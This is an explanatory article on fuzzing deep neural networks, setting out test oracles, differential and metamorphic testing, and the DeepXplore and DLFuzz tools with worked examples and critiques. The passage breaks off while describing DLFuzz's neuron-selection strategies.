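# Fuzzing a single deep neural network with adversarial inputs

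## Fuzzing, test oracles and adversarial inputs

Fuzzing is a form of automated software testing in which a program, the fuzzer, repeatedly changes known inputs, runs the system under test on each changed version and keeps the useful ones. The name comes from a 1988 class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin. The testers fed random input to Unix command-line utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Researchers have since applied fuzzing to deep neural networks, the layered models behind image recognition and most other current AI. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traced the earliest work of this kind to 2017 and collected 89 papers up to April 2025.

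Applying fuzzing to a neural network is not straightforward. A fuzzer for ordinary software relies on crashes to detect errors and on branches in the program's code to detect new behavior, but a neural network rarely crashes and has almost no branches.

### What a classifier computes

These tests usually target an image classifier, a network that takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list of classes. The network receives the image as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). Those numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation,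 which goes to the neurons of the next layer.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's errors become small. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) explains that early layers typically detect edges and colours, and later layers combine these into things like noses and wheels.

The last layer has one neuron for each class, and its activations are the class scores. F_c(x) denotes the score of class c on image x. A final step usually rescales the scores to add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

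A tester who has the weights can also compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the input. The gradient is a list of partial derivatives ∂F_c/∂xᵢ, one per pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the score for c changes as that one pixel gets brighter. For a small change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) to the image,

F_c(x + δ) ≈ F_c(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂F_c/∂xᵢ.

Training holds the image fixed and differentiates with respect to the weights. Pei and colleagues explain that testing swaps these roles, changing the image while the weights stay fixed. Adding a small multiple of the gradient of class c's score with respect to the image raises that score, and repeating the step (gradient ascent) raises it further. A fuzzer can therefore steer an image towards a wrong answer instead of waiting for random changes to produce one.

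### Adversarial inputs and how far they lie from the original

An adversarial input is a slightly changed input that makes a network give a wrong answer. In *DLFuzz*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet correctly labels a photograph "school bus", but labels it "ostrich" after a change too faint for a viewer to notice.

Some arithmetic shows how such a faint change can have such a large effect. Suppose a grey image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every entry of the gradient has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing one pixel by 0.01 changes the score, before any rescaling, by 0.0001. If every pixel changes by 0.01, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative, the contributions add up and the score rises by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. That may well be enough to change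 the predicted class, although no single pixel has changed visibly.

Testers use two main measures of the size of such a change:

- L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one value, max |δᵢ|.

The change just described has an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Turning a single black pixel white also has an L2 distance of 1, but its L-infinity distance is 1. A cap on L-infinity distance limits the change to each pixel, whereas a cap on L2 distance limits the total and allows the change to be concentrated in one spot. Neither distance measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a sharply drawn image sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance on both measures, even though anyone would call the picture the same.

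The cap on the size of the change keeps the change hard to see, and it also gives the tester a reason to believe that the right answer has stayed the same. Pei and colleagues observe that a larger change might turn the picture into something else, so the search for adversarial images has to either keep to tiny, invisible changes or have a person check the results.

### The loop of an ordinary fuzzer

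The best-known fuzzer for conventional programs is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 and which a community of developers now continues as AFL++. It is a coverage-guided fuzzer: it keeps a mutated input for further mutation when that input exercises something new in the program. The project's documentation, AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, gives the procedure, which in slightly simplified form runs like this:

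1. The tester supplies a few input files, for instance small valid images if the program under test is an image viewer. They are the first seeds, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes the next seed from the queue and trims it to the smallest file that still produces the same behaviour.
3. It mutates the seed many times over. It flips bits, adds or subtracts small integers, overwrites bytes, and deletes or duplicates whole blocks.
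4. It runs the program on every mutated file.
5. If a run takes a branch that no earlier run took, the fuzzer adds that file to the queue as a new seed.
6. If a run crashes or exceeds a time limit, the fuzzer saves the file for the tester to examine.

Then it returns to step 2 and carries on, often for days or weeks.

For step 5, AFL inserts a few instructions at each branch point when the program is compiled. These record which block of code the run came from and which it went to. Runs through blocks A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E execute the same blocks but produce different records, because only the first jumps from B to C.

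This feedback makes a large difference. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* reports a test of the original AFL on the Unix program patch. Blind mutation reached 265 distinct jumps and got no further than the first four bytes of a valid patch file. With feedback and a comparable number of runs, the fuzzer reached 2,597 jumps, nearly ten times as many, and built a patch file with four complete sections, because each partial success became the seed for the next attempt. The figures come from AFL's own developer and cover a single target program.

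### Why a network breaks the loop

McKeeman (1998) writes in *Differential Testing for Software* that a crash "is never the right answer". A crash signals a fault on any input, however garbled, so a fuzzer can detect faults this way without any information about what the program is for. But a classifier that labels a school bus "ostrich" finishes normally and returns a well-formed list of scores, and nothing in the run distinguishes the error from a correct result.

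Step 5 also fails, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions on different numbers whatever the image shows. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. After the first image, almost no mutation counts as new, so the queue stops growing and the fuzzer mutates blindly again. Fuzzers for networks therefore measure novelty by the network's activations. The first such measure was neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The same single input covered less than 10% of the neurons.

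Testing whether a neural network's answers are correct also requires different mutations. AFL can corrupt a file in any way, because the program should handle any file without crashing. But a mutated input to the network must still have a correct answer, and an image of random pixels has none.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle decides whether an output is correct, and the difficulty of getting one is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes this problem as a bottleneck because decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically have left open how to check the outputs. In the paper's terms, the crash check is an implicit oracle, since it relies on general knowledge that holds for nearly every program.

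The obvious oracle for a network is a person who labels each input, but fuzzing produces too many inputs for that to be practical. The sample status screen in the AFL++ documentation shows 27.4 million runs after eight and a half hours. Networks run more slowly than small Unix tools, but a person labelling one input per second without rest would need 317 days to label that many. Some labels also require expertise. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is malicious without executing it.

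Software engineers met the same difficulty long before neural networks became common. Elaine Weyuker called some programs "non-testable" because people write them to find answers that nobody has yet. An image classifier labeling new photographs fits that description well.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it misses no failures, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that it raises no false alarms. For a classifier, the crash check is complete but nearly useless, because it accepts every wrong label. In general, no oracle can have both properties, so testers use partial oracles, which check some relation that correct outputs should satisfy and don't require the correct outputs themselves. Nearly everything below builds on two partial oracles from conventional software testing.

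### Differential testing

Differential testing runs several programs on the same input and looks for differences in outputs that should match. McKeeman developed it at the computer maker Digital to test C compilers. A generator wrote random C programs, and each compiler translated every program. The test system compared the outputs of the translated programs with each other, so no one had to work out what each program should print. It kept a test for inspection if the compiler under test crashed or the outputs differed, and discarded the rest.

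The method found faults that a human tester would be unlikely to think of looking for. One compiler could not read the number 0x000001 if it had too many leading zeros, and another rejected the legal expression 1==1==1.

However, two compilers can disagree and both be right, because the C standard leaves the result of some constructs open. McKeeman dealt with part of this problem by regenerating each suspicious program with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarding the test if the program had broken the rules of the language. A mistake shared by all the compilers is harder to deal with, because their outputs agree and the test system discards the test.

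Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. In their tool, DeepXplore, the comparable programs are networks built for the same task. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right on the same road image, at least one of them is probably wrong. This comparison is a cross-referencing oracle, which requires the tester to find or train at least one more network for the task.

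### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually set aside a test that reveals no error, although its input and output can be used to construct further tests.

A tester who runs a program that computes sin x to a hundred digits on x = 1.234 has no table of correct values to check the output against. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 1.234 and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the true value. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because a program that returned zero for every input would also pass, as would one that always got the sign wrong.

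The 1998 paper applies the idea to a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a road network. The answer is hard to check on a large map, but if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in such a program, so that it overwrote a stored distance without checking that the new one was shorter. The program returned a plausible distance of 34 from c to a, but reversing the query exposed the fault. With one-way roads, the relation no longer holds and the check would raise false alarms. Testers therefore have to know the problem well enough to choose a true relation, and Barr and colleagues consider the automatic discovery of such relations the biggest challenge in the field.

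Differential testing compares the outputs of two programs on one input, f₁(x) and f₂(x), while metamorphic testing compares the outputs of one program on two related inputs, f(x₁) and f(x₂). Guo and colleagues confusingly present DLFuzz as a "differential fuzzing testing framework", but it runs a single network on an image and on a minutely changed copy, and flags the copy if the label changes. Differential testing in McKeeman's sense requires at least two comparable systems, so the check in DLFuzz is metamorphic in form. More exactly, it is an invariance check, because the answer should not vary under a mutation that ought not to matter.

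The relation behind that check is weaker than the identity sin(π − x) = sin x, which is a theorem. The tester has to assume that two nearly identical images deserve the same label, and supports that assumption by keeping the L2 distance between them small. The assumption is safe for a clear photograph of a bus, but less safe for a carelessly written 4 that already looks much like a 9.

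## DeepXplore: several networks checked against one another

DeepXplore does not need a mutated image to keep the label of its seed, because it compares the outputs of several networks on the same image. The image only has to still have one right answer. DeepXplore can therefore make changes that anyone would notice, such as darkening a whole scene. In one example from Pei and colleagues, a driving network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design correctly steers left on a photograph of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

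The tool doesn't need labels for its seeds, but it does need the weights and activations of every network under test. It searches for inputs that make the networks disagree and activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. In a 2019 version of the paper, Pei and colleagues explain that they combine these aims because high neuron coverage alone may expose few errors, while a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same underlying fault.

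### Neuron coverage

A neuron is active on an input x if its activation aₙ(x) exceeds a threshold t. For a set T of test inputs and a network with a set N of neurons, neuron coverage is

coverage(T) = |{n ∈ N : aₙ(x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

The formula printed in the paper has "for all" in place of "for at least one". This must be a mistake, because under the definition in the paper's text, a neuron is covered if at least one input activates it. In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8. Suppose a second picture activates four neurons, two of them new. Coverage then rises to 7/8 under the definition in the text, but under the printed formula it falls to 2/8 and no further test could raise it.

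When some layers produce much larger activations than others, Pei and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before applying the threshold, so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Whether a neuron counts as active then depends partly on the other neurons in its layer, and the neuron with the largest activation always counts as active.

The case for neuron coverage assumes that each neuron tends to detect one feature by itself, so an inactive neuron marks an untested rule. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour blue. If the network mistakes a clown with a blue nose for a car, ordinary test photographs are unlikely to reveal the error. Neuron coverage can miss it too, because the error depends on both neurons being active together. A photograph of an ordinary face and another of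 a blue car would cover both neurons without testing the combination. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), a commentary that includes replies from the DeepXplore team, suggests also counting combinations and sequences of active neurons. The team replied that they were considering something similar.

In one of two experiments that support neuron coverage as a measure, ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code in all 15 networks tested, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. This comparison is weak evidence for neuron coverage, since almost any quantity that varies from image to image would be more informative than code coverage.

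The other experiment used LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, out of about 84 active for each image, while two images of different digits shared only 45.9. Neuron coverage therefore depends on what an image shows, although neither experiment tests whether higher coverage exposes more errors.

### The objective, term by term

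The search starts from a seed that all the networks assign to the same class c. DeepXplore picks one network at random, network j, and tries to move it off c while the others stay. Writing Fₖ(x)[c] for the score of class c in network k, it looks for an image x that maximises

obj(x) = Σ_{k≠j} Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · aₙ(x).

The sum over k ≠ j is large when the other networks still give class c a high score. The term with the minus sign increases as network j's score for c falls, whichever class network j moves to. The last term is the activation of a neuron n that no test has yet activated, so increasing it pushes that neuron towards the threshold.

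Suppose three networks give "car" the scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the third is network j. With λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term, the objective is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.92 = 0.93. If a darker image lowers the scores to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30, the objective rises to 1.35. If the image becomes so dark that all three scores drop to 0.30, the objective falls to 0.30, so ruining the image for every network does not help the search.

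The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on lowering network j's score than on keeping the other scores high, and a larger λ₂ puts more weight on coverage. In the main experiments λ₁ was 1 or 2 and λ₂ was 0.1 or 0.5.

### The search loop

All three terms are differentiable, so DeepXplore can maximise their sum by gradient ascent on the image:

1. Take the next seed and find the class c that the networks agree on.
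2. Choose network j at random.
3. Choose an inactive neuron in each network. (The formula above shows only one, but the published algorithm adds up one per network.)
4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the image.
5. Alter the gradient so that the coming step respects the constraints on what may change.
6. Add s times the altered gradient to the image, where s is the step size.
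7. If network j now gives a different answer from the others, save the image as a test, record which neurons it activated and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

The search ends when neuron coverage reaches a target that the tester has chosen.

DeepXplore cycles through its original seeds and, unlike AFL, does not put successful inputs back into a queue. Coverage influences the direction of each step rather than which inputs to mutate further, so DeepXplore is not strictly a coverage-guided fuzzer.

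The step size, s, greatly affects how quickly the search finds a disagreement. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, finding the first disagreement took an average of 9.3 seconds with s = 0.01, 1.06 seconds with s = 10 and 6.66 seconds with s = 100. Small steps require many iterations, while large ones can repeatedly overshoot an image that causes a disagreement.

### Keeping the changed inputs realistic

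Gradient ascent without restrictions would mostly add noise. DeepXplore therefore changes the gradient at step 5 so that only certain mutations are possible. For images, Pei and colleagues used three kinds:

- Lighting: every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient decides which.
- One rectangle: only the pixels inside a small rectangle change, as if something were blocking part of the camera's view.
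- Many tiny rectangles: small patches at random positions may become darker but never brighter, which imitates dirt on the lens.

The lighting constraint reduces a gradient with thousands of entries to a single choice between brighter and darker, so the search can only change the brightness of the seed image.

Malware detectors need other rules, because a mutated file must still work. For Android apps, DeepXplore changes only features of the manifest, the file where an app declares its components and requests permissions. It may add entries but not remove them, since an app that loses a permission might stop working. For PDF files, it follows an earlier study's list of which features may increase, which may also decrease, and which must stay fixed.

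These rules allow a check that needs no second network. A malicious app that requests one more permission is still malicious, so a detector that then classifies it as benign is wrong, however other detectors classify it. In one example, the changes that led a detector to reclassify an app as benign included a newly declared Bluetooth feature.

The constraints give less assurance for images. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a separate model to estimate how probable an image is, given the training data, and classed any test image whose estimate fell below a cut-off as invalid. On average, 42% of the tests from three tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, were invalid. An image can fail this check and still be legible, so the 42% may include meaningful images. But invalid images can inflate coverage. On the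 digit classifier LeNet-1, 100 valid DeepXplore tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the total to 80.8%.

DeepXplore's range of mutations is also narrow. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic changes, such as snow or rain on a road, have no gradient the search could easily follow.

### Disagreements found in 15 networks

The main experiment covered five datasets with three networks each. For every run, Pei and colleagues drew 2,000 seeds at random from the dataset's test set. The image runs used only the lighting constraint.

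| Dataset | Networks | Differences found for each network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Udacity (road images with steering angles) | three variants of DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal (PDF files) | networks with two, three and four hidden layers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
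| Drebin (Android apps) | three networks of different sizes | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 differences per 2,000 seeds, even though the networks did reasonably well on ordinary test images. LeNet-5, for example, labelled 98.96% of MNIST test images correctly, yet DeepXplore found 827 differences for it. These counts are not error rates, because DeepXplore searches for the brightness at which the networks disagree, and the experiment doesn't show how often a camera would produce such an image.

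Pei and colleagues call the differences "erroneous behaviors", but they are inferring an error from the disagreement, which is valid if the input has a single right answer. An image of a digit usually has one, but Foretellix points out that a car can often turn either left or right, and that two sound driving systems may differ slightly on which turns are safe. Someone then has to review the flagged cases by hand and decide which network, if any, was wrong.

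On a laptop with a graphics card, and with step size 10, DeepXplore found the first difference between the networks in 0.62 seconds on MNIST, 0.55 seconds on the driving data and 0.21 seconds on PDF files. Android apps took the longest, at 7.65 seconds.

### Switching the coverage term off

To test what the coverage term contributes, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST with λ₂ = 1 and with λ₂ = 0, which removes the term. They ran this comparison three times with 2,000 seeds. They measured diversity by the average L1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) between the generated images and their seeds.

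| Run | Diversity, off → on | Neuron coverage, off → on | Differences, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised diversity by 7% to 30% but lowered the number of differences by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues regard this as a good trade. Tiny changes to one image that already causes a disagreement can produce many differences, so the count alone is a poor measure of a test set.

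The argument is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Distance from the seed does not measure how much the generated images differ from one another or how many separate faults they expose. Since only the lighting constraint was applied, a larger distance mostly means a larger shift in brightness. The runs also vary so much that diversity in run 3 with the term on was lower than in runs 1 and 2 with it off. The term raised coverage itself by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

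With equal numbers of inputs, DeepXplore covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random test images and 33.2% more than adversarial images. On MNIST, it reached 100% neuron coverage in about seven seconds from nine seeds, but Pei and colleagues had left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

A laptop can reach the coverage target in seven seconds, so reaching it cannot mean that testing is complete. Foretellix gives the example of a driving network whose developers forgot to train it for driving on the left, which could have full coverage and still have many faults. The DeepXplore team agreed that full coverage does not guarantee that all possible bugs have been found. *A Whitebox Solution for Blackbox-Like Behaviors*, the commentary published alongside the 2019 version, predicted that other researchers would improve on the metric. In *Is Neuron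 Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) later doubted that raising neuron coverage is a meaningful goal.

### Networks that are almost the same

DeepXplore cannot find a disagreement between two identical networks, so Pei and colleagues measured how different two networks have to be before it can. They trained LeNet-1 on the 60,000 MNIST training images for ten epochs (passes through the data), then trained variants that each differed from it in one respect. For each variant, they counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find the first disagreement, averaged over 100 seeds.

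Differences in the training data were the hardest to detect. The search took an average of 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images, 504 when they differed by 1,000, and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by a single image, the search timed out after 1,000 steps without finding a disagreement. The only other timeouts were in the control cases, which had no difference.

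When one network had five more epochs of training than another, a disagreement appeared after 454 steps; with forty more epochs, it appeared after 210. Differences in architecture took far fewer steps to expose. With one additional filter per convolutional layer (a filter is a small grid of weights that the layer applies at every position in the image), a disagreement appeared after 70 steps, and with four, after 19.

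A different kind of search can do better when the networks are very similar. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with compressed copies, such as ones that store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. In three such pairs, the copy and the original disagreed on at most 0.62% of the ordinary test images. The gradient is often unavailable for a compressed network, so the paper's tool, DFLARE, mutates the image, uses only the two networks' output scores and favours the kinds of mutation that have moved those scores further apart. Across 21 pairs of networks, it found a disagreement from every seed image it tried, after about 25 queries on average. Two networks can therefore agree on nearly all of a test set and still disagree on images that are easy to produce from it.

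### Labels by majority vote

Each new image needs a label before it can be used for retraining, but a disagreement between networks does not show which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues use the answer that most of the networks give, assuming the majority is more likely to be right. They added 100 images labelled this way to the MNIST training set and trained the three LeNet networks for five more epochs. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images.

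The vote depends partly on the search that produced the image. The objective rewards images on which every network except j keeps the seed's class c, so with three networks the majority will usually be the two that the search has kept at c. The vote therefore tends to return the seed's original label. After a modest change in brightness, that label is very probably correct because the digit has not changed, and the agreement of the two networks adds little evidence. With only two networks, there is no majority when they disagree.

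Pei and colleagues also used disagreement between networks to find mislabelled training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on MNIST and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the clean network labelled 9 and the other labelled 1. Because they knew which network was clean, they could attribute these disagreements to the mislabelled data. By looking for the training images most similar to the generated ones, they correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

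### The need for a second network

Pei and colleagues acknowledge two limits of differential testing. The first is that it needs at least two networks for the same task. They argue that several are usually easy to find, because developers often train their own versions to suit their needs or improve accuracy.

That is true of standard image benchmarks, where anyone can download a dozen classifiers. Foretellix objects that companies in a competitive market may have no access to each other's systems. DeepXplore also needs the networks' weights, which a competitor is even less likely to share. Some later tools don't need the weights. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses an image-generating network to produce the tests and needs only the outputs of the two networks it compares.

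A tester who cannot find a second network has to train one. Pei and colleagues report that training the image classifier VGG-16 takes up to seven days on a single graphics card, while computing a prediction and its gradients takes about 120 milliseconds per image. In the time needed to train another network, the tester could therefore run roughly five million such computations on the existing one. A compressed copy takes much less computing time to make, but it tends to repeat the original's mistakes, so comparing the two mainly exposes faults introduced by the compression.

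### Blindness to shared mistakes

DeepXplore also cannot produce a test for a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues argue that this is not a significant problem in practice, because most networks are built and trained independently and so are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The chance that all the networks fail together depends on how closely their errors are related. If three networks each get 1% of images wrong and their errors are unrelated, all three fail together on about one image in a million. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from a gap that all three share, they fail together on about one image in a thousand. The networks in the DeepXplore experiments differ in architecture, but the three in each group learned from the same dataset, so anything missing from it was missing for all three. Foretellix raises the same worry, noting that comparing driving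 networks will expose a failure to handle a tsunami only if at least one developer thought of tsunamis.

Adversarial inputs give another reason for doubt, because an image that fools one network often fools others that do the same job. When Foretellix raised this point, the DeepXplore team replied that in their experiments some errors carried over from one network to another but many did not, and that differential testing is meant to find the latter. The team thus conceded that errors which do carry over stay hidden. Measurements of the kind discussed below are needed to show how common those errors are. The team also mentioned the alternative of testing one network by itself with changes too small to see.

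## DLFuzz: one network checked against itself

DLFuzz tests a single network with changes too small to see, an approach the DeepXplore team had mentioned as an alternative. Guo and colleagues presented it in 2018, a year after DeepXplore. Its oracle is the invariance check introduced above, which compares the network's answers before and after a mutation.

Much of the rest of DLFuzz comes from DeepXplore. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes DLFuzz as based on DeepXplore's implementation, and both tools define neuron coverage the same way and use gradient ascent on the image. DLFuzz adds a queue of seeds, as in AFL, and new rules for choosing which neurons to activate. Like DLFuzz, *Test4Deep*, a later tool for single networks, searches for images whose predicted label differs from that of the original.

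### The loop

The tester supplies a list of unlabelled images, the network and a few settings. By default, DLFuzz considers k = 4 rival classes, pushes up m = 10 neurons and mutates each seed up to three times. For each image x, the loop runs like this:

1. Start a seed list that contains only x.
2. Take the seed at the front of the list, x_s, and remove it from the list.
3. Run the network on x_s. Note the predicted class c and the k classes with the next-highest scores.
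4. Choose m neurons to activate, using one or more selection strategies.
5. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the image.
6. Turn the gradient into a small change, for instance by keeping only the sign of each entry, and add it to the image. The result is the mutated image x′.
7. Run the network on x′, note its label c′ and update the record of covered neurons.
8. Measure the L2 distance between x′ and the original image x.
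9. If x′ has raised neuron coverage by enough and the distance is small, add x′ to the seed list.
10. If c′ differs from c, save x′ as an adversarial input and stop mutating this seed. Otherwise return to step 6, until the seed has had its three mutations.

The loop then goes back to step 2 for the next seed. When the list is empty, it moves on to the next image, keeping the record of covered neurons.

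The published pseudocode computes the gradient once per seed and adds the resulting change to x_s on every pass. Unless step 6 involves randomness, all three passes produce the same image. Presumably each pass should instead add the change to the previous pass's image. *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop that way, with the same gradient added three times.

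The other point is that the pseudocode takes the label c from the current seed x_s, whereas the paper's prose compares the mutated image with the original. The two agree for the first seed, which is the original, but an image whose label has flipped can become a seed if it raised coverage. If the network classifies a mutated 9 as a 4, that image becomes a seed, and a further mutation brings the label back to 9, the pseudocode would record a correctly classified image as an adversarial input. Storing the label of x before the loop begins avoids this.

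Guo and colleagues also vary the settings in the instructions for their public code. Their example command for ImageNet uses ten neurons, three mutations per seed and an activation threshold of 0.25. The one for MNIST uses five neurons, five mutations and a threshold of 0.5.

### The objective

Writing c₁, …, c_k for the rival classes and n₁, …, n_m for the chosen neurons, DLFuzz tries to increase

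obj(x) = Σᵢ F_{cᵢ}(x) − F_c(x) + λ · Σⱼ a_{nⱼ}(x).

The first sum adds the scores of the rival classes, and the next term subtracts the score of the class the network currently predicts. Together they push the image towards the boundary where the label changes. The last sum adds the activations of the chosen neurons, weighted by λ.

Both class terms push the image away from c, and unlike DeepXplore, DLFuzz has no other networks to constrain the search. Without a limit on the size of the change, the search could turn a 9 into a real 4 and then report the network's correct answer as an error. The change therefore has to stay small for the check to be valid.

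Using several rivals keeps the search from being tied to the runner-up, but it also makes the objective a less reliable sign that the label has flipped. Suppose the scores add up to one, k = 4 and λ = 0. An image that scores 0.28 for its original class and 0.18 for each of four rivals has an objective of 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, yet it keeps its original label. An image that scores 0.49 for its original class and 0.51 for a single rival has an objective of only 0.02, although its label has flipped. With k = 1, a positive value would guarantee a flip, because the rival's score would exceed the original's.

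### One step worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow on paper. Its neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.3),

and its two class scores are

A = h₁ and B = h₂ + 0.3.

These are raw scores, before any rescaling. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds 0.5.

The seed is the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.4). It gives h₁ = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and h₂ = 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2. The outputs are then A = 0.6 and B = 0.5, so the network predicts A. The seed covers h₁ but not h₂, so neuron coverage is one half.

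B is the only rival class. Suppose the tester sets λ = 1 and chooses the uncovered neuron h₂. The objective is then

obj = B − A + h₂ = (h₂ + 0.3) − h₁ + h₂ = 2h₂ − h₁ + 0.3.

Both neurons receive positive sums, so ReLU leaves the sums unchanged near this seed. Raising x₁ by a small amount raises h₁ by twice that amount and lowers h₂ by that amount, so the first entry of the gradient is 2 × (−1) − 2 = −4. Raising x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂, so the second entry is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, and the gradient is (−4, 3).

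Keeping only the signs leaves (−1, +1). With a step of 0.03, x₁ falls to 0.47 and x₂ rises to 0.43.

| | Seed | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Image (x₁, x₂) | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.47, 0.43) |
| h₁ | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| h₂ | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Score A | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Score B | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Answer | A | B |
| Neurons covered | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The answer has changed from A to B, so DLFuzz saves the new image as an adversarial input. h₁ was already covered and h₂ is still well below 0.5, so coverage has not changed and DLFuzz does not add the image to the seed list.

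In this network, the failure occurs one step from the seed, but covering h₂ takes six steps. Each further step of the same kind raises h₂ by 0.06, so h₂ first exceeds 0.5 at the sixth step, when the image has reached (0.32, 0.58).

The coverage term can also make failures harder to find. If the tester chooses h₁ instead and sets λ = 2, the objective becomes B − A + 2h₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.3, and its gradient is (1, 0). The same step size moves the image to (0.53, 0.40), where A = 0.66 and B = 0.47. The gap between the scores grows from 0.10 to 0.19 because h₁ supports the original class. Both the choice of neurons and the value of λ therefore matter, yet the paper gives no default for λ.

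### Which images become seeds

The seed list gives DLFuzz the feedback that DeepXplore lacks. DLFuzz further mutates an image that has activated new neurons, and one original can lead to several adversarial inputs. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the network first recognises a photograph of a ruler, then labels one mutated copy "paper" and another "pencil box". Coverage helps set the direction of each step and determines which images DLFuzz keeps.

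New coverage becomes harder to find as testing goes on, so DLFuzz gradually lowers the coverage gain an image needs to join the queue. Each image must still cover at least one new neuron, so a run on LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, can add at most 52 seeds to the originals. For ResNet50, the limit is 94,056.

To join the list, an image must also lie within an L2 distance of 0.02 from the original, x. DLFuzz measures this distance from x rather than from the current seed, so repeated small changes cannot move a seed far away. However, the limit applies only in step 9. Step 10 checks only the label, so an image can count as an adversarial input even if it is too far from x to become a seed. In the worked example, the image's L2 distance from the seed is √(0.03² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.042, about twice the limit. An adversarial input can therefore lie up to three steps farther from x than a permitted seed.

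The paper does not give its distance formula but refers to the computation in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which presents an algorithm for finding changes that fool a network and uses them to measure how robust it is. The limit of 0.02 makes more sense as a fraction of the image's own length, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), which would allow a typical change of about 2% in the pixel values. It can hardly be a plain L2 distance on pixel values between 0 and 1. VGG-16 usually receives 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 numbers, so a distance of 0.02 spread evenly over them would change each by about 0.00005, less than a seventieth of the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

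### Choosing the neurons

DeepXplore picks inactive neurons at random. DLFuzz offers four strategies, which the tester can use singly or together:

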